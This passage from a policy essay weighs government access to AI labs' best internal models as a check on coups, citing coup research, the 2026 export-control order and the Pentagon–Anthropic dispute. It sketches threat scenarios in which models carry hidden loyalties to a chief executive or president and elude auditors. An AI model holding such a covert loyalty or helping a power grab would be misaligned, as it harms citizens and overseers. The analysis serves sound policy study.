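The comparison probably holds best for resentment. Officers rebelled when they thought the ruler meant to replace them, and lab executives might react similarly to government access that looked like a first step to nationalisation. In De Bruin's results, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, whereas presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. If that pattern reflects how threatened the army felt, a government could reduce the danger by committing in law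 to access the models only for defence and investigation.

### Powers the government already has

The government can threaten insiders without having their model. Police can arrest an executive, and American law punishes conspiring to overthrow the government by force with up to twenty years in prison. With a court order, officials can search a lab and seize its computers, and in an emergency they could cut off its electricity.

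Emergency powers have limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that Truman had no authority to do so. A president facing an actual coup would probably have a stronger case, but the coup might be over before the courts ruled.

Informal pressure also works on a company that needs the government's goodwill. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the company, which could in theory have ignored the request. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

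These threats are weaker if the government depends on the company it is threatening. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet Transformer reported that the White House was working on guidance to let agencies use Mythos. Penalties for coups abroad have a similar problem. Inkstick quotes Singh as saying that they are weak and inconsistently applied, and that Western countries fail to act for fear of disrupting security relationships. A government whose army and agencies ran on one lab's models would have the same reason to go easy on that lab's chief executive.

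### The order of 12 June 2026

The export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the clearest example of these powers in use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it by letter three days after the company launched Fable 5. RUSI attributes the order to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

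The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all its customers because cutting off only foreigners would have been too complicated. Amodei was at the G7 summit in France that month, and after meeting company leaders there, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

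One letter therefore took a leading company's two strongest products off the market for eighteen days. This suggests that a government can control a lab without access to its best model. If officials can do this over a suspected jailbreak, an executive has good reason to expect a far stronger response to a coup.

The order would have worked badly against a plot. It cut off customers but didn't stop American staff from using the models, which widened the access gap between insiders and customers. An order meant to stop an executive would have to cut off the executive's access first. The order also reportedly didn't cover the successor to Mythos, the model that insiders would have wanted most.

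Anthropic's weakness also mattered. It gave in because it needed customers, investors, courts and a working relationship with the government, and none of its models could have protected it from the police. A stronger company would be harder to deter. In the invented example above, with a 20% chance of success and no parity, doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 raises the expected loss to 24, which is enough to stop the executive. If the lab's lead raises the chance of success to 60%, the penalty would have to exceed 500, because a plotter who expects to win doesn't expect to be punished. Threats of arrest and seizure can deter a coup on their own only while it would probably fail anyway.

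The June episode is therefore good evidence that the government did not need parity in 2026, at least against a company that sells its models openly. It is weak evidence about a lab that has automated its research, controls factories and keeps its best model to itself. Officials might need such a lab's own AI to detect an offense.

### The danger of hurrying a plotter

Announcing parity could provoke an attempt that would not otherwise have happened. In the 1960s Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's president, expanded his personal guard regiment and planned a new militia separate from the army. According to De Bruin's account on the Page 99 Test website (2020), army officers took the plans as a sign that Nkrumah meant to replace them. In February 1966, while he was on his way to Vietnam and the army's top officers were abroad, a colonel moved troops towards the capital. They quickly captured the presidential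 palace, the defence ministry, the radio station and the post office. Afterwards the police commissioner complained that Nkrumah had given the guard modern weapons while neglecting the army.

The officers moved before the counterweight was ready. A lab insider could face the same choice. Take the executive from the first example, who without parity has a 20% chance of success and an expected net gain of 8 from trying now. The executive thinks the lab's lead will grow, raising the chance to 40% and the expected net gain to 31 next year. A patient plotter would wait, and might lose interest, leave the company or get caught in the meantime.

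Suppose the government now announces that parity will begin in six months. Once it begins, an attempt would lose 17 on balance, so the executive gains nothing by waiting and does best to act at once. If the announcement had come earlier, when the chance of success was only 10%, acting at once would have lost 3.5 and the executive would have done nothing. So a government has an easier task if it sets up access while a coup is still unlikely to succeed than if it waits until it fears a lab. Research on dictators suggests the same. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from recent findings that the timing of coup-proofing is essential to its success, because the army may retaliate.

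The period between announcement and access is the most dangerous, and it is hard to avoid in a democracy, where Congress debates laws in public and agencies take months to install secure computers. Officials could shorten it by building the computing capacity first, under the existing voluntary agreements, and announcing full access on the day it starts. They could also limit what an insider can do in the meantime, such as by requiring two people to approve any use of a helpful-only model. A chief executive would have less warning than a Ghanaian colonel, who could see the new regiment growing over several years, but would also need less time to act.

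## When the government is the danger, and who else could hold access

A government with access to a lab's best models could use them to stop a coup or to stage one. Premise 7 of the argument for parity is that the state is neither seizing power itself nor helping the insiders seize it. Davidson and colleagues don't assume this, and they count heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters.

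In one of their scenarios, a government takes control of AI development for security reasons, and only a few senior officials, including the president, can use the best hacking models. Meanwhile, the army replaces many of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, the president hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another scenario, which involves no robots, a head of state with a huge staff of superhuman AI advisers wins landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively and stages a cyberattack that appears to come from a foreign power. The head of state uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

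In both scenarios, only the plotter has the best AI. Under parity the lab's staff would have the same models, but that would protect the country much less than it might seem. Officials who learn of a plot inside a lab can send the police, while lab employees who learn of a president's plot can tell a newspaper or refuse to work, then hope that someone with power acts.

### Whether parity only moves the danger

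Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 2025 report with Davidson and Finnveden, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that remedies aimed at one kind of power grab could backfire by making another actor's attempt more likely. Parity is an obvious candidate. Let L be the chance of a successful coup by lab insiders and E the chance of one by the executive branch. If parity cuts L by a fraction a and raises E by a fraction b, the total risk falls only if

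a × L > b × E.

Suppose companies account for 4 percentage points of Davidson's 10% for the United States and the government accounts for the other 6. If parity halves the company risk, it removes 2 points, so it does more harm than good if it raises the government risk by more than a third. If the split is 2 and 8, it does more harm than good if it raises the government risk by more than an eighth. Nobody knows the split, or how much parity would change either risk.

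In 2026, government access to the labs' best internal models would probably have added little to the danger from a president. The executive branch could already buy public models only a couple of months behind the labs' own, and few plots depend on a two-month lead. But the added danger grows as a lab's best model gets further ahead of everyone else's, which is also what makes insiders more dangerous. A government that waits for access until parity with the labs is clearly needed will give its leader a far more powerful model than Congress, the courts and the press can use.

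### Checks that depend on people

In July 2026 Forethought argued that AI will weaken checks on government that are already weak. It thinks the South Korean commanders who refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 probably prevented a greater catastrophe. AI systems in their place would refuse only if someone had trained them to.

This creates a problem for parity, because the helpful-only model that an agency needs for its investigations won't refuse a president either. One answer is to give it only to a small testing and investigating unit that logs its use and requires several people to approve it, while the army and the tax authority get versions that can refuse. That would work only if the unit could resist a president who wanted the helpful-only model used throughout the government.

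Slow bureaucracy also limits governments. Many have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a thorough search of one person's tax returns, company filings and public posts takes 200 hours. Ten thousand investigators, each working 1,800 hours a year, could do 90,000 searches. In the earlier example, 20,000 copies of a model made an agency useful for defending government networks. Running around the clock, the same number of copies could do 876,000 searches a year, enough to look for an offence by almost every politician, journalist and donor in the country.

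Outsiders would struggle to notice if a government misused a model. Forethought says government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, so a lab can't see what an agency does with its model. Legislatures often lack the access and staff to check, and much of the work is secret. Forethought says companies are also losing the internal friction that once limited their bosses, but it sees a special problem in government because of its size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

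### Officials who shape the model they test

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an administration could also use its testing access to change the model itself. A lab depends on the executive branch for contracts, security approvals, chip export licences and antitrust decisions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. When officials with that much influence over a lab judge its model's behaviour, the lab has a strong incentive to work out what they want and change the model to suit them, even if they never ask.

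The foundation's precedent is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. A district court and an appeals court thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. A citizen who sued over suspected government pressure on a lab might also lack standing, and would have even less evidence, since a slight change in a model's advice is harder to notice than a deleted post.

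A model secretly loyal to the president would be a more serious problem than one that flatters the government's opinions. Better auditing tools wouldn't help, because the auditors would be working for the person the model served. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for legislators. It thinks labs might welcome this, because if officials asked a lab to plant something in a model, the lab could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it.

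### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over who sets the terms when a government uses a lab's AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model.

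In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without its limits on lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within days, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

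Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. It offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The Pentagon argued that a supplier can't have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that people accountable to Americans should define the terms of war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

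Two incidents made the Pentagon's worry more concrete. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander in battle can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

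The courts split. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misapplied a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which seems inconsistent with treating the company as a potential saboteur. By then the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't alter it or shut it down.

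In September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had kept it from doing some tasks for government users. Lin had described one such case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic has no remote off-switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that never change. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case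 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May she had called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will take the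 case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Each side's criticism of the other was right. "Any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a court rules otherwise. Forethought notes that the only rule governing autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a later secretary could withdraw. Anthropic's limits came from the executives of a private company, the people state parity is meant to keep in check. Lab executives who can veto military operations have some of the power that the coup literature warns about. Congress is the obvious body to set such limits, and the defence bill it has to pass every year gives it a regular chance to do so.

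The technical evidence partly supports parity. A government that holds its own copy of a model doesn't have to fear that the lab will switch it off in a crisis, though someone could still have trained a loyalty into it beforehand. But the lab also can't stop the government from misusing that copy. The episode also shows how much pressure an administration will apply to get the terms it wants. Within a week, the administration called the same company both a threat to national security and essential to it.

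### When a lab and a president work together

Most of the case for parity assumes that the lab and the government watch each other, which they won't do if they are partners. In Kokotajlo's scenario, lab leaders bring the White House into their secret because they need protection. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a milder mutual dependence that already exists, in which the government needs the leading labs for its strategic edge and a rising stock market, and the labs will accept a great deal of government control to stay in the race.

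A president and a lab's chief executive could do things together that neither could do alone. The executive can train a hidden loyalty into a model but doesn't command an army. The president can order the army to adopt the model, classify the evaluation and dismiss an official who objects. Davidson and colleagues consider the buyer's inspectors one of the main obstacles to a secretly loyal army, but in this case the inspectors would work for a president who wants the model to have that loyalty.

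A lab and a president could collude without parity, but the lab would have to hand over its best model improperly, and employees on both sides might ask why. Under parity the transfer is legal, officials have a budget for it, and regular classified meetings between the lab and the government look normal. Parity therefore makes collusion easier without making it easier to detect. Giving more parties access helps only if they don't report to the lab or the president.

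The Anthropic dispute is some evidence that labs and presidents don't automatically become partners. But Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Competition between labs usually guards against coups by insiders, but here it let the government look for the lab with the fewest objections. Employees may be a better check for now. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, and Forethought would like researchers across the labs to agree on uses they won't work on. That check will weaken as the labs need fewer researchers.

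### Who holds the models

The table compares five ways of distributing a lab's best internal models. The entries are judgements and not measurements.

| Who can use them | Risk of a coup | Risk that dangerous capabilities spread |
|---|---|---|
| Lab insiders only | High if one lab is far ahead | Low, apart from theft |
| The executive branch only | High, because it also commands the army and police | Low, apart from theft |
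| Both | Lower from insiders, the same or higher from the executive, and high if they collude | Low, with one more place to steal from |
| Several branches of government, parties and outside bodies | Lowest, if each can use the models and act on what it finds | Moderate |
| Everyone | Low, unless attacking is much easier than defending | Highest |

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of organisations that have access. If each has a 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous capability escape, the chance that at least one does is 2% with two organisations, 18% with twenty and 87% with two hundred, about as many as Project Glasswing had invited by June. The 1% is invented, and it should be lower for organisations that use a model on the lab's computers, because they can misuse it but can't lose its weights. The risk still grows with each added organisation, which is why the fourth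 row's aim is a short list of holders who are independent of one another, rather than sharing with anyone trustworthy. Davidson and colleagues propose a rule by type of capability, which would make the list shorter for weapons than for strategy.

### Selling every internal model

Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that companies should have to offer any model they use internally for anyone to buy. This would do more against insiders than parity would, since competitors, journalists and opposition politicians could all use the same models as the chief executive. It also wouldn't require a list of approved users, which a president could control.

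Giving the public a model on the same day as staff would also give it to hackers, and defenders would lose the head start that Project Glasswing gave them. The lab could sell a filtered version, as it did with Fable 5, but insiders would still have something better. Allowing a few months for safety work would restore most of the insiders' present lead. Even with the same model, a newspaper could not afford to run a million copies. The Stimson Center expects a freely available equivalent of Mythos within about a year anyway, and would rather spend on patching and resilience than on keeping models from people. This is a good argument about a model like Mythos, but a weaker one about a lab whose models are improving so fast that a model released a year late is no threat to it.

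A rule like this would also last only as long as the executive tolerated it. The export-control order in June took two models off the market in a day, and the same power could block the sale of a new one.

### Letting rival labs in

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would require a lab that starts using a model internally to let researchers at other labs use it too. Its main purpose is to make racing less attractive. Today, a lab with the best coding model can use it to build better models of every kind, so other labs feel they have to race to automate their own research. If researchers at every lab could use that coding model, building it would no longer give one lab a research advantage.

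Requiring labs to give rivals access to their best internal models would also make it hard for one lab to pull far ahead, and most insider plots that depend on a lead need a large one. Rival labs have the staff and computing power to use the model at scale, an interest in exposing a plot, and far fewer people than the general public. An inspector would have relatively little to check beyond whether rivals can use the same model as the lab's staff. But a lab could charge prohibitive prices or serve a weakened version, and a model known only to a chief executive would escape this rule, like the others. In the short term, the rule would probably speed up the labs that are behind.

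Having several labs offers partial protection against a president, because an administration would have to win over more than one. But all of the labs depend on the administration for contracts and chip exports, and none has the authority to stop it.

### Outside researchers and auditors

Nardo wants researchers outside the labs to have access to better models, and Kokotajlo would give access to at least ten thousand such researchers. Leicht prefers a smaller group of professional evaluators, which already have more expertise than anyone else outside the labs. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach. Leicht argues that if such organisations become better than the National Security Agency at evaluating models, intelligence agencies will find it harder to claim that only they can do the job.

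Outside researchers are good at detection but can do little else. They could show that a model served the chief executive or the president and publish the evidence, but they couldn't patch the army's robots or arrest anyone. They are therefore a poor replacement for officials but a useful addition to other holders of access, particularly against collusion between a lab and the government, because they lose little by embarrassing both. Their independence needs protecting, since a lab can withdraw their access and a government can classify their results.

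### Congress, courts and opposition parties

Hadshar wants the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists to have frontier AI as well as the executive. American legislators are currently behind, since congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as everyone else, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If the lab's insiders are about 75 days ahead of the public, the early access in Executive Order 14409 can put the executive up to 30 days ahead of Congress. Giving the executive alone full parity with the lab would put it about 75 days ahead. Making executive access a stronger check on the lab therefore also widens the gap between branches of government. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, a three-month delay in access in early 2029 means working at a ninth of the speed.

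Congress would need enough AI to read the government's records, look for flaws in its legal arguments and test the models it buys, but it wouldn't need as many copies as the executive. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, with automatic warnings to a congressional committee or a court like the one that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance. It also wants whistleblowers in secret programmes to be free to talk to Congress, and more capacity at the GAO. For a government-run project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a technical board that Congress empowers to block decisions, and advance plans for responding to an internal power grab. An agency with access to a lab's best model could have a similar board.

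If the president's party controls the legislature, it may not want to look for abuses. That is the reason to give the opposition access by right, just as leaders of both parties already get briefings on covert operations. Parties would be tempted to use the models to win elections. This is less dangerous if they can all do it, but small and new parties would probably be left out. Legislators and their staff also leak, which is a reason not to give them weapons designs but matters less for logs and strategy.

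Courts can overrule a president, but they are slow and can only decide the cases that people bring. Anthropic's California ruling came six months after the designation, and the other case was still unresolved after eight months. Better models would help judges and clerks read faster, but wouldn't shorten the time each side gets to reply. A coup would be over in days, so courts are a better safeguard against a president who dismantles the checks over several years.

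### Models that follow the law

All these remedies distribute access, whereas training AI to follow the law would limit what anyone could do with it. Under this proposal, known as law-following AI, a system would refuse illegal instructions even from its owner. Cotra supports a version in which labs train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Law-following AI has the great advantage of applying to insiders, presidents and partnerships alike, because the constraint is built into every copy.

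A rule that AI must follow the law is also the hardest to specify. Forethought's open questions include which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break one. Davidson and colleagues add that a plotter could use another AI to write a convincing legal justification. Some steps towards a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty in an AI, aren't clearly illegal. A narrower rule, that AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order, avoids some of these problems, but someone still has to decide what counts as undermining it.

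The Anthropic ruling adds a difficulty. If a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is a supply-chain risk whatever its motives, a supplier that trains one to refuse orders it thinks unlawful might be a risk too. The Pentagon could call that a private veto built into the software. Congress could settle this by requiring models to refuse such orders, so that refusal was no longer the supplier's choice. Even then, the rule would not bind a helpful-only model, and checking that the other models had this training would again need an auditor outside both the lab and the executive.

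### The case for the state

The best argument for giving the state access before anyone else is that only the state can lawfully use force. An auditor, journalist or rival lab that discovers a plot has to call the police, who may fail to stop it if their AI is worse than the plotters'. Every other remedy therefore depends on officials having access to good models, but none of them provides that access.

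The state is also the only one with a duty to defend the country against coups as well as foreign attacks, and voters can punish it if it fails. A rival lab may stay out of a fight, and a newspaper may decide it lacks the evidence to publish. Thayer's point about accountability applies more strongly here than in the dispute over contracts, because the public can remove a president at the next election but can't remove a lab's chief executive.

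Wider access also makes secrecy harder. An agency that finds a flaw in a missile system can't tell two hundred organisations about it before the fix is ready, and one investigating a lab's executives doesn't want them to know its methods. Selling the model to everyone would give it to foreign intelligence services on the same day. This secrecy is useful only while the lead lasts, but those are the months when a plot by insiders is most dangerous.

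These reasons justify giving the executive branch access to a lab's best models, but they don't justify making it the only holder outside the lab. Some of them are reasons against that, because the monopoly on force that helps officials stop a plotting lab executive also makes a plotting president harder to stop. Secrecy has the same drawback. Leicht warns that once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies will keep arguing that only they know how to handle it, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether that is true.

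Elections are a weaker check if whoever has the models can use them to win, so it matters that opponents get access before a campaign starts. Giving the same models on the same day to a small group of cleared legislators from both parties, with their own technical staff, would keep most of the secrecy. It would add perhaps a few dozen people to the thousands of lab employees who, according to the America First Policy Institute, already have unrestricted access.

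Leicht thinks that states will take control of frontier AI regardless of anyone's preferences, because officials have the motive and the means and the risks are real. If so, the realistic choice is whether the executive has sole access or shares it, and delay favours the executive. Leicht urges Congress to pass even a modest law soon, because laws written during a crisis, such as the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, have tended to give the executive more power.
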